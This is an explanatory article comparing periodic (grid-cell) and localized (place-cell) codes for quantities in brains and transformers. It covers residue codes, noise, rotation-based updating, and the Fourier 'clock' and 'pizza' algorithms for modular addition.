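# Periodic and localized codes for continuous quantities in transformers

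## Two ways to represent a quantity, in brains and in transformers

Brains and artificial neural networks both represent quantities, such as a position, a number or a year, in the joint activity of many units. These units are nerve cells in a brain, and simple computing elements that each output one number in an artificial network. They can represent a number such as 37 in more than one way. One unit could be strongly active at 37, weakly active at 35 and 39, and silent at 60, with other units responding the same way around other numbers. Or the network could have no unit for 37 and instead combine one signal for "ends in 7" with another for "in the thirties". The first signal is equally strong at 7, 17 and 87, and the second is equally strong at 31 and 38, but between 0 and 99 only 37 produces both.

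The vocabulary comes mostly from neuroscience. A unit's tuning curve is its average response plotted against the value of the quantity it responds to. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, write it as an expected value because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. In a localized code, each unit responds to one limited range of values, and the ranges together cover the whole scale. In a periodic code, each unit's response repeats at a fixed interval, called its period, so the response gives the quantity only up to a multiple of that period. For example, a unit that responds to numbers ending in 7 has period 10, and a unit that responds to numbers in the thirties has period 100 if it responds again in the 130s and 230s.

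The phase is the position within one repetition. Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, compute it as the remainder divided by the period:

phase of n for period T = (n mod T) / T

For example, 37 has phase 0.7 for period 10 and phase 0.37 for period 100. A module is a group of units that share one period and differ in phase. Ten units, one for each possible last digit, would make a module of period 10. Many numbers have the same phase in one module, but combining several modules narrows down the candidates, over a range that depends on the periods and the noise.

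### Place cells and grid cells

The standard example of a localized code is the place cell. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) used electrodes to record 76 units in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, across 23 rats. Eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing one direction. The clearest of the eight also required an experimenter's hand resting firmly on the rat's back. The evidence was thin, and the paper presented it as preliminary, but later recordings confirmed the finding. A place cell is now usually described as having a single confined firing field.

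Grid cells encode position periodically. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded from a region that feeds into the hippocampus while rats ran around an enclosure two metres wide. Each cell fired at many places, which formed a regular lattice of equilateral triangles. The distance between neighbouring firing fields ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but varied by only about 3 cm within one cell's lattice. Cells recorded at the same electrode had lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different phases, meaning the lattices were shifted relative to one another.

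Earlier experiments had used smaller boxes, in which the same kind of cell showed several firing fields but no evident pattern. The pattern appeared only when the box was large enough to hold a few repetitions. Similarly, a unit with period 100 that is tested only on the numbers 0 to 99 has one bump in its tuning curve, so it looks exactly like a unit in a localized code.

Grid cell spacings vary in steps rather than smoothly. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, examined 968 grid cells from 15 rats and found that the spacings in every animal fell into clusters, called modules. One rat's 62 cells had spacings concentrated around 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 cm. Averaged over animals, each module's spacing was about 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. This is only a tendency, since the ratios between successive modules in the rat above range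 from about 1.25 to 1.5. Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014), in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, estimate that an animal has fewer than ten modules in total.

Place cells and grid cells also differ in how they respond to a new room. When a rat enters one, a different set of place cells becomes active, and the relation between any two cells' firing fields appears to be random. But two neighbouring grid cells that are out of phase in one room stay out of phase in the next. A grid-cell module therefore behaves as a rigid unit, which is part of why *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) connects grid cells with path integration, which means updating an estimated position from one's own movement.

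### What there is to measure in a transformer

Researchers have found both kinds of code in language models. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes number representations with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 alongside a character count represented by units that resemble place cells.

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens: words, pieces of words, or numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. For each token the model keeps a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, which every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step from one layer to the next as

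h(after) = h(before) + a + m

where a is the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP layer. An attention head gives weights to the current token and the tokens before it and adds a weighted mixture of information from them, which is how anything known about one token reaches another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons, and it makes sense to plot a tuning curve for each of them.

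It makes less sense for individual entries of the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP layers read the stream through weight matrices, which measure how far the vector extends in particular directions. These directions rarely align with a single entry, so researchers look for the directions instead.

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict some property from the activation vector. For instance, in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one to predict n mod T from the vector of the number n. If the probe succeeds on numbers it was not fitted on, one matrix multiplication can extract the information from the vector.

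A probe cannot show that the model uses that information. Activation patching tests this causally. Suppose the model can solve both 37 + 5 and 62 + 5. The experimenter runs it on the first problem and stores the residual-stream vector on the token 37 at some layer, then runs it on the second problem and replaces the vector on the token 62 at that layer with the stored one. If the model's score for the answer 42 rises above its level in an ordinary run on 62 + 5, the stored vector carried something that the rest of the computation relied on. Kantamneni and Tegmark average this rise over 100 pairs of problems. They also patch in a vector computed from a formula they fitted to the activations. If this vector works nearly as well as the original, the formula captures most of what the model needs from the original for addition.

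### Circles, kernels and manifolds

The formulas in question are mostly built from Fourier features. A Fourier feature of period T is the pair

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

Because cos² + sin² = 1, the pair is a point on a circle of radius 1. Its angle is 2π times the phase, so increasing n by one moves the point 1/T of the way around the circle, and after T steps it returns to where it started. With T = 10, the number 37 lies at 252 degrees, at about (−0.31, −0.95), and so do 7, 17 and 27. With T = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine is +1 or −1, so the circle reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers.

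The cosine and the sine are two units with the same period and phases a quarter-turn apart, which makes a Fourier feature a very small module. It is also a sufficient one, in the sense that a wave with any other phase is a weighted sum of the two:

cos(2πn/T − θ) = cos θ · cos(2πn/T) + sin θ · sin(2πn/T)

A later layer can combine these two signals linearly to get the wave that peaks at numbers ending in 7. To look for such features in Llama, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) fits two probes for every period from 1 to 150, one to the cosine and one to the sine.

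Another way to compare codes is through their similarity kernel: the similarity of the vectors for two values, as a function of the difference between the values. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For one Fourier feature, the dot product of the pairs for n and n + Δ is cos(2πΔ/T), whatever n is. Several features simply add up. With periods 10 and 100 in equal strength, the kernel is

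K(Δ) = cos(2πΔ/10) + cos(2πΔ/100)

This gives 2 for identical numbers, 1.81 for a difference of 1, −0.05 for a difference of 5, and 1.81 again for a difference of 10, so 37 is about as similar to 47 as to 38, and hardly similar to 42. In a localized code with closely and evenly spaced bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ, the kernel is proportional to exp(−Δ²/4σ²), which has a single peak at Δ = 0 and falls toward zero as the difference grows. In real activations, the similarity of two vectors usually also depends somewhat on where the two values lie on the scale, so one has to average over pairs with the same difference to get a kernel.

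As the quantity varies, the activation vector traces a curve or surface called the feature manifold. For a single Fourier feature, the manifold is a circle in a plane. For a localized code, it is a curve that bends into new dimensions as one unit becomes inactive and the next becomes active. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that narrower tuning curves make the manifold bend more sharply and spread over more dimensions. "Manifold" has a strict meaning in mathematics, but Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that its use here is part convention and part hope. In practice, they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which the activations appear to lie.

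The manifold does not determine the tuning curves. Rotating a whole set of response vectors generally changes the tuning curves of individual units but preserves every distance between vectors, and therefore the kernel. Kriegeskorte and Wei make this point about neurons. It is stronger for the residual stream, where there was already little reason to single out individual entries.

### Sparse autoencoders

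If single entries are not the natural units, one can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, with x an activation vector written as a row, it has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = zD = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_cD_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of z is zero or positive. The rows D₁, D₂ and so on are the decoder directions, each of length 1. Many SAEs also add a constant to xW, which acts as a threshold for each unit. Training adjusts W and D to minimise

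‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, for example the sum of the entries of z, weighted by λ. A TopK SAE enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries in its encoder and setting the rest to zero. In a synthetic test by Bhalla and colleagues, the vectors have 128 dimensions and the dictionary has 512 units, of which at most 4 can be active at once.

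Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Its encoder column in W determines when it fires, and it adds its decoder direction in D to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Like other units, latents have tuning curves. Because activations cannot be negative, a latent can move the reconstruction only one way along its decoder direction, which matters for waves that take both positive and negative values.

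### Contents, use and latents

"The model uses a periodic code" can mean that the model's activations contain one, that later layers use one, or that an SAE's latents look periodic. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Even what researchers find in the activations depends on how they measure them. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, on the same text. A Fourier transform of the number vectors showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in both, and the peak at period 10 was larger in the LSTM. But a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so widely scattered that the ten groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear readout requires a peak in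 the spectrum, but the LSTM result shows that a peak is not sufficient.

A model's answer may not depend on information that a probe can read from its activations. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open-weight models to count long rows of identical items. A linear readout recovered the count from the last token of the prompt at every depth they tried, but moving the activation along the readout's direction left the answer unchanged at essentially every site. In three of the models, however, shifting the count across the item tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, so a patching result applies only to the particular token and layer tested.

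The latents of an SAE are a further step away, because they belong to a second network with its own training objective. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line on a curved manifold, and that families of sparse features divide this manifold much as place cells divide a room. The manifold is part of the model itself, but where the divisions fall also depends on the dictionary of features. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of latents can describe the same manifold, so two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting points may divide it differently and be equally correct.

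## What each code stores well and what it makes easy

Suppose a network has to keep track of a position between 0 and 419. The simplest localized code uses 420 units, one per position. A periodic code can do the same job with 19 units, split into four modules of 3, 4, 5 and 7. In each module, the only active unit is the one whose number, counting from 0, equals the remainder when the position is divided by the module's size. For position 37, the active units are 1, 1, 2 and 2.

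No other position in the range leaves these four remainders. If two positions leave the same remainder after division by 3, their difference is a multiple of 3, and the same goes for 4, 5 and 7. Since no two of these numbers have a common factor, a difference that is a multiple of all four is a multiple of 3 × 4 × 5 × 7 = 420. This is an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem. If the remainders are a, b, c and d, the position is

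n = (280a + 105b + 336c + 120d) mod 420

The number 280 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and no remainder when divided by 4, 5 or 7. Each of the other coefficients does the same for its own module. For position 37, the sum in the brackets is 1297, which is 37 more than 3 × 420.

Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, applied this arithmetic to grid cells. Rats forage over distances of 100 m to 1 km, but the largest lattice spacing recorded by then was about 70 cm, and extrapolating to the unrecorded part of the brain region gave at most 1 to 10 m. Several short periods together can cover much longer distances. In one of their examples, periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 distinguish 1,007,760 positions, and the scheme above would need 80 units to represent them. Each added module multiplies the range of a periodic code, whereas a localized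 code needs another unit for every extra position.

The drawback of the periodic code is that a small slip in one module causes a large error in position. Suppose the position is 0 and the activity in the 7-unit module slips to the next unit. The remainders are now 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the code for position 120. The same slip in the 3-, 4- or 5-unit module instead gives position 280, 105 or 336, respectively. In the localized code, a slip to the next unit changes position 0 to position 1.

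Comparing 420 units with 19 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Real tuning curves overlap, so the relative activity of two neighbouring units can indicate a position between their peaks. A localized code can therefore have fewer units than positions. But overlap can also reduce the number of units needed in each module of a periodic code.

### Nested codes and residue codes

The example above is a residue code. Its periods are coprime (no two share a factor greater than 1), so its range is their product, which is far greater than the longest period. The alternative is a nested code, in which a module with a long period gives the rough position and modules with shorter periods refine it, so the range is only the longest period. Vágó and Ujfalussy treat the two as complementary proposals for what grid cells do.

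The same 19 units can also form a nested code for 420 positions if the four modules have periods of 420, 140, 35 and 7. The three units of the first module each cover a third of the range, the four units of the second divide each third into blocks of 35, the five units of the third divide each block into runs of 7, and the seven units of the last pick out single positions. So a residue code does not save units compared with a nested one, but it avoids long periods, since none of its periods is above 7.

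In the nested code, a slip of one step moves the position by 140, 35, 7 or 1, depending on the module, so extra protection for the coarse modules would prevent the worst errors. The nested code also makes it easy to tell which of two positions is larger, because the coarsest module in which they differ determines the order. Comparing remainders one by one in a residue code does not give the order. For example, 59 leaves 2, 3, 4 and 3, and 60 leaves 0, 0, 0 and 4.

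However, updating a nested code of this on-or-off kind requires carrying, as in ordinary arithmetic. When the position changes from 6 to 7, the finest module returns to its first unit and the next module advances. In a residue code, every module advances by one unit at every step, independently of the others. Fiete and colleagues count this among the residue code's main advantages for an animal that constantly updates its position.

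The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which researchers have reported for numbers in language models, mix the two designs. Periods 2 and 5 form a small residue code with a range of 10, so together they determine the last digit. For instance, a number that leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 ends in 2 or 7, and if it is odd it ends in 7. The step from 10 to 100 is nested. All four periods together have a range of only 100, their least common multiple, so 37 and 137 have the same phase in each of them. A model that handles larger numbers needs something else to distinguish numbers that differ by a multiple of 100.

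Period 10 adds no range, but it makes the last digit easier to read. Suppose a later layer scores each possible last digit with the similarity kernel. If periods 2 and 5 have equal strength, the correct digit scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong digits, four steps away in either direction, score 1.31. With period 10 added at the same strength, the correct digit scores 3 and no wrong digit scores above 0.5, so it would take much more noise to produce a wrong digit.

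### How far apart nested periods should be

A nested code can have a few modules with widely spaced periods or many with closely spaced ones. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, worked out which choice needs the fewest cells. They begin with an animal that has to know its position on an 8 m track to within 1 m. It could use eight place cells, or six grid cells in three pairs. The first pair distinguishes the two halves of the track, the second distinguishes the two quarters within each half, and the third distinguishes the two metres within each quarter.

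In general, let r be the ratio between one period and the next smaller one. A firing field in one module must not be wider than the next period, or the next module could not tell which of its own repetitions the animal is in. With fields as wide as this limit allows, a module needs a number of cells proportional to r. To distinguish R positions takes ln R / ln r modules, so the total number of cells is proportional to

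r · ln R / ln r

The factor r / ln r is 2.89 for r = 2, 2.73 for r = 3 and 4.34 for r = 10. It is smallest when r equals e, where the factor is also e, about 2.72. On a surface the number of cells in a module grows with r², so the best ratio becomes √e, or about 1.65.

This result assumes that the brain uses only the most active cell in each module. If it instead combines the noisy responses of all cells optimally, the ideal ratio falls to about 2.3 on a track and 1.44 on a surface. The ideal is lower because a smaller ratio suppresses false secondary peaks, which appear when one module's repetitions overlap with the uncertainty left by coarser modules. Wei and colleagues therefore expect ratios between 1.4 and 1.7 for realistic neurons. Stensola and colleagues measured an average of 1.42, and an earlier data set has a mean of 1.64, both within this range.

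The agreement is good, but the test is not very strict, because any ratio from 1.43 to 1.96 in the first model, or from 1.28 to 1.66 in the second, needs at most 5% more cells than the optimum. It is also unclear whether the periods form a geometric series. Dorrell and Whittington note that recording several modules at once is difficult, and that models of how modules develop predict non-geometric series that also seem to fit the measurements well.

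Wei and colleagues also assume, unlike Fiete and colleagues, that the range is no larger than the longest period. Their reason is that a place cell receives input from perhaps a quarter of the region that contains the grid cells, so it may not receive input from all the modules that a residue code would require.

The count of cells does not transfer directly to transformers, because a Fourier feature takes up two dimensions whether its period is 10 or 100. Jumping from one period to the other needs no extra units, but it does require precision. Once the period-10 feature has determined the last digit, the period-100 feature has to be accurate to within 5, or a twentieth of a turn, to identify the tens digit.

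### Resolution and noise

Neuroscientists often measure fine resolution with Fisher information, which captures how strongly the responses change when the quantity changes slightly. If the noise is Gaussian, independent across units and of variance 1, the Fisher information is the sum of the squared slopes of the tuning curves. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the smallest detectable difference as at least a constant divided by its square root. For a Fourier feature of period T, the sum is

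(2π/T)² · (sin² + cos²) = (2π/T)²

which is the same at every position. At equal strength and noise, a feature of period 10 therefore resolves differences ten times smaller than a feature of period 100. But Fisher information is a local measure. It does not register that the period-10 feature confuses 37 with 47.

In two or more dimensions, resolution also depends on how the firing fields are arranged. Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2015), in *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, show that the densest packing gives the best resolution as long as the fields do not overlap. On a surface, the triangular lattice of real grid cells gives 15.5% more Fisher information than a square lattice with the same number of cells. In three dimensions, the densest lattice, which is how grocers stack oranges, gives about 41% more than a cubic one. These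 gains compound in a nested code, because a more precise module allows the next one to be finer. Over 5 to 10 modules, Mathis and colleagues calculate a combined gain of 2.1 to 4.2 times on a surface and 5.7 to 32 times in three dimensions. One-dimensional quantities such as numbers or years do not benefit, because there is only one way to space fields evenly on a line.

Real periods are not whole numbers with convenient factors, and noise also limits the range of a residue code. With noise, two positions become indistinguishable when all their phases nearly match. Vágó and Ujfalussy show that with two modules this must happen at a distance proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the phase error as a fraction of the period. With M modules the limit on range grows as (1/δ)^(M−1), so at an error of one tenth each further module multiplies it by roughly ten.

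How close a code gets to this limit depends on its periods. If two modules have a ratio of 1.5, their phases coincide exactly after three of the shorter periods. The best ratio is the golden ratio, about 1.618, but some of the worst ratios lie arbitrarily close to it, and it is hard to see how a brain could tune itself so precisely. It may not need to, because Vágó and Ujfalussy found that even randomly chosen periods come close to the optimum with realistic noise and a realistic number of modules.

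A residue code can also use part of its range to detect or correct errors. Suppose the 19 units only have to represent positions 0 to 59. Two different positions can then agree in at most two of the four modules, because positions that agree in three are at least 60 apart. An error in one module therefore never produces another valid position, so it can be detected. If the positions only run from 0 to 11, two of them agree in at most one module. After an error in one module, the true position still matches more modules than any other, so the error can be corrected. Fiete and colleagues suggest that rats have this kind of spare capacity, because the range they calculate for the grid code exceeds the distances over which rats forage.

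The brain benefits only if some circuit corrects the errors. *On the organization of grid and place cells* (Schwartz and Koyluoglu, 2017) simulates such a circuit, in which additional "constraint neurons" each compute a weighted sum of grid-cell and place-cell activity. These neurons learn weights that make the sum close to zero whenever the activity corresponds to a real position. A sum far from zero indicates an error, and feedback then adjusts the cells responsible.

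With four modules of 20 grid cells and 10 place cells, this procedure restored the complete pattern when a few cells were wrong, but practically never when about four cells were wrong. It also worked only if each module contained several cells with the same phase and each group of constraint neurons connected to a single module and all the place cells. Without the duplicate cells, the procedure sometimes added errors. The correction is therefore limited, and the duplicates it needs reduce the number of cells that the periodic code saves.

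Place cells are better than grid cells at telling distant positions apart. Ost and Reynaud-Bouret (2023), in *Neural Coding as a Statistical Testing Problem*, calculated how long one must observe n idealised neurons to distinguish two positions on a circular track. Place cells can separate positions about 1/n of the track apart, while grid cells can separate positions about 2⁻ⁿ of the track apart. With 20 neurons, these distances are about a twentieth and a millionth of the track. But place cells need less observation time as the distance grows, and one fixed place code comes within a constant factor of the best possible time for place cells at every distance they can resolve. Whether any single grid code can match this flexibility is an open problem.

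### Updating by rotation

If the position changes by k, the angle of a Fourier feature with period T changes by 2πk/T, wherever it started. The new pair is

cos(2π(n+k)/T) = cos(2πk/T) · cos(2πn/T) − sin(2πk/T) · sin(2πn/T)

sin(2π(n+k)/T) = sin(2πk/T) · cos(2πn/T) + cos(2πk/T) · sin(2πn/T)

The coefficients on the right depend on k but not on n, so the same matrix performs the step from every position. With T = 10, adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees. It takes 37 from 252 degrees to 360, the angle for numbers ending in 0, and 38 from 288 degrees to 396, which is equivalent to 36, the angle for numbers ending in 1. Several features can rotate in parallel, each by its own angle, with no carrying between them. This also holds for nested periods, because the coarse phase advances a little at every step rather than only when the fine phase wraps around.

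Computing the cosine for the next number requires both the current cosine and the sine. With a period of T = 10, the cosine is 0.81 for numbers ending in 1 or 9. Adding 1 should change it to 0.31 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no rule, linear or otherwise, can compute the new cosine from the old one alone. The sine distinguishes the two cases because it is positive for numbers ending in 1 and negative for those ending in 9.

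Other one-dimensional codes have the same problem. If a single number g(n) changes by the same factor w at every step, then g(n) = wⁿ · g(0), which grows without limit, shrinks toward zero, stays constant or, when w is −1, only distinguishes even from odd. A plain magnitude such as g(n) = n can be updated by a constant step, but by addition rather than multiplication, and its activity has to keep growing with the range. If the activity has a fixed maximum, a longer range means smaller differences between neighbouring values, which noise soon makes impossible to distinguish.

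Dorrell and Whittington write the general requirement as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) · g(x) for every position x

where g(x) is the vector of responses and W(Δx) is a matrix that depends only on the step. They report that this forces the code to consist of a small number of Fourier features. One can see why by applying the matrix for a single step over and over. Along each eigenvector, which is a direction that the matrix only multiplies by some number λ, the response after n steps is λⁿ times the original. To keep the activity bounded over an unlimited range without letting it die out, λ must have size 1. For a matrix of real numbers, this leaves constants, a sign that flips at every step, and rotations in a plane.

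A localized code can meet the requirement on a closed ring, with a matrix that moves each unit's activity to its neighbour. But that matrix needs a separate connection for every position, so a step of one takes 420 connections for 420 units, and learning the step from 37 to 38 does not help with the step from 177 to 178. The 19-unit residue code needs only 19 connections for the same step, and each connection in its 7-unit module serves 60 positions. Place cells, unlike the grid cells of a module, lose their relations to one another in a new room, so an animal with only place cells would also have to relearn its transitions there.

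Updating is even harder when cells have several irregularly placed fields. Dorrell and Whittington explain that one active cell and a direction of movement no longer determine which cell should be active next, so the network has to learn a transition for each combination of active cells.

There is good evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration. In one experiment cited in the review, removing a type of glutamate receptor disrupted the grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. In transformers, the closest parallel may be the attention heads that shift a character count along its manifold.

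However, the rotation argument assumes that the matrix for the right step is already in place. If the step is a variable, as when a model adds two numbers it has just read, the formulas above multiply features of one number by features of the other. A fixed matrix cannot compute these products, so the network has to approximate them nonlinearly.

### Where place codes win

The comparison so far has mostly been between grid cells and place cells with one field each. In large environments, many place cells have several fields of different sizes, as seen in bats flying through a 200 m tunnel. Dietrich, Waniek and colleagues (2024) simulated such a tunnel to compare the codes in *Grid codes vs. multi-scale, multi-field place codes for space*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to choose each network's parameters, then measured how well one could recover the position in half-metre steps.

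Without noise, the grid code was the most efficient. Three modules of nine neurons were enough for a median error of zero. The best multi-field codes also reached zero, but with 50 neurons and dozens of fields per neuron.

The ranking changed when Dietrich and colleagues silenced neurons at random. The best multi-field codes kept their median error below 1 m after losing a quarter of their neurons, whereas almost all the grid codes did much worse after losing only 5%. The number of neurons alone does not explain this, since grid codes with 57 and 63 neurons also did worse than multi-field codes with 50. Only a grid code with 171 neurons did comparably well. The difference is probably due to redundancy, since many neurons cover each position in a multi-field code, while each phase in a small grid module may depend on a single neuron.

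This does not show that the bats' code is optimal either. The algorithm mostly eliminated the mixture of field sizes that makes the real cells unusual, and produced many small fields of similar size. It also selected networks for accuracy with all neurons intact, which did not favor grid codes with spare neurons. Selecting for accuracy with some neurons damaged could produce grid codes that tolerate damage better.

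Dorrell and Whittington reach a related conclusion from theory. They argue that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration, but not the most efficient code overall. If one cell in a module can't distinguish two places, neither can any other cell in that module, which is wasteful if the code only has to tell places apart. When neurons are scarce and the code doesn't have to support path integration, cells with randomly scattered fields do better. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best, even if the code has to support path integration.

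Which code works best also depends on how a later stage reads it. In the reviewed theories, objectives that reward only a linear readout of position lead to place cells or to a single module. Several modules help only under a nonlinear objective, which stops rewarding a code for separating two positions further once they are easy to distinguish.

Researchers disagree about where the lattices come from, and the dispute has gone through several rounds of rebuttals. In an influential group of models, lattices emerge when place cell activity is compressed into fewer dimensions with all responses kept positive. This works if each place cell has a ring of inhibition around its field, but it generally fails for plain bumps, which real place cells look more like. The models also tend to produce lattices at two different orientations instead of a proper module of shifted copies.

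Many neural networks trained on path integration develop grid cells, but closer study of standard recurrent networks found that cells with striped firing patterns update the position estimate. These networks can keep track of position without their grid cells, so the presence of grid cells is weaker evidence than it first seemed that they are the natural solution to the task.

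## Periodic codes in small transformers trained on one task

A fixed matrix can shift a Fourier feature by a fixed step, but adding two input numbers requires products of their features. The best understood network that computes such products is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

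The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

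### From two circles to one sum

To the network, the numbers are at first 113 arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Training then arranges their embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream, on a few circles. Each circle is a Fourier feature of some frequency k, written here as

( cos(wa), sin(wa) ) with w = 2πk/113

The frequency k is the number of turns around the circle between 0 and 113, so the period is 113/k. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Their periods range from 2.2 to 8.1.

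The next step combines the circles for a and b into a circle for their sum. This is the rotation from path integration, with b as the step:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

The sine also needs two products, which attention can supply. At the equals sign, each head's weight on a is roughly 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The vectors being weighted are also made of waves, so multiplying them by the weight produces terms such as cos(wa) · cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues found that two heads work this way, each at a single frequency, while the other two mostly amplify the embeddings. The MLP's nonlinearity also creates products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, squares and products of waves at one frequency account for over 85% of the variation in activity.

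The last step scores every candidate answer c with cos(w(a+b−c)). For a given c, this is a linear combination of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), so the output weights can compute it. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. The logit is a weighted sum of these scores over the five frequencies.

The weights and activations fit this description closely. The matrix that maps neurons to logits is made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, plus a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. The predicted waves in a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along these directions.

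Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits considerably increased the loss (the error that training minimises). Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

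### Why one frequency leaves near-ties

A smaller modulus makes the computation possible to follow by hand. For example, 7 + 8 modulo 11 is 4. At frequency 1, each number is 32.7 degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 7 lies at about (−0.65, −0.76) and 8 at (−0.14, −0.99). The product formulas give (−0.65, 0.76) for the sum, which is the position of 4.

The table shows how each candidate answer scores at frequency 1, at frequency 4 and at both together.

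| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.84 | −0.65 | 0.19 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 7 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0 and 8 | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.61 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.96 | 0.42 | −0.54 |

With either frequency alone, the correct answer scores only 0.16 higher than the runners-up. The runners-up are 3 and 5 at frequency 1 but 1 and 7 at frequency 4, so adding the scores from both frequencies increases the lead to 1.30. With all five possible frequencies, the correct answer would score 5 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5.

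The ties are much closer with a modulus of 113. Because 113 is prime, the numbers occupy 113 different points on every circle. At each frequency, two wrong answers lie next to the correct one and score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 14, these two answers are off by 8. Frequency 35 gives the same two answers −0.99, and with all five frequencies at equal strength, each scores a total of 1.40, against 5 for the correct answer.

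One frequency would therefore be enough in a network with perfect precision and very large weights. But turning a gap of 0.0015 into a logit difference of 10 would require multiplying the scores by about 6,500. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, works against such a large multiplier. The extra frequencies, like period 10 alongside periods 2 and 5, add no range and only make the correct answer stand out more.

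Multiple frequencies also provide redundancy. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time into a single state vector, on the same task. The network used six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and removing two left it at 100%. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four, and chance with all six. The transformer's loss rose after the removal of a single frequency, which is consistent with Rangamani's result because loss also rises when a network gives the right answer with less confidence.

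### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the algorithm described above the clock, since it adds angles as one does when working out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They found another algorithm, the pizza, in a transformer with constant attention, trained on addition modulo 59. Constant attention cannot multiply features of the two numbers. It can only add their vectors, which gives

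cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum therefore end up on one line through the centre of the circle. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices, hence the name. The MLP has to identify the line whichever side of the centre the point is on. An absolute value is enough for that, and two ReLU neurons can compute one. The resulting logit at each frequency is

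|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's logit is the second factor alone. The first factor is a weakness because it is zero when a and b lie opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

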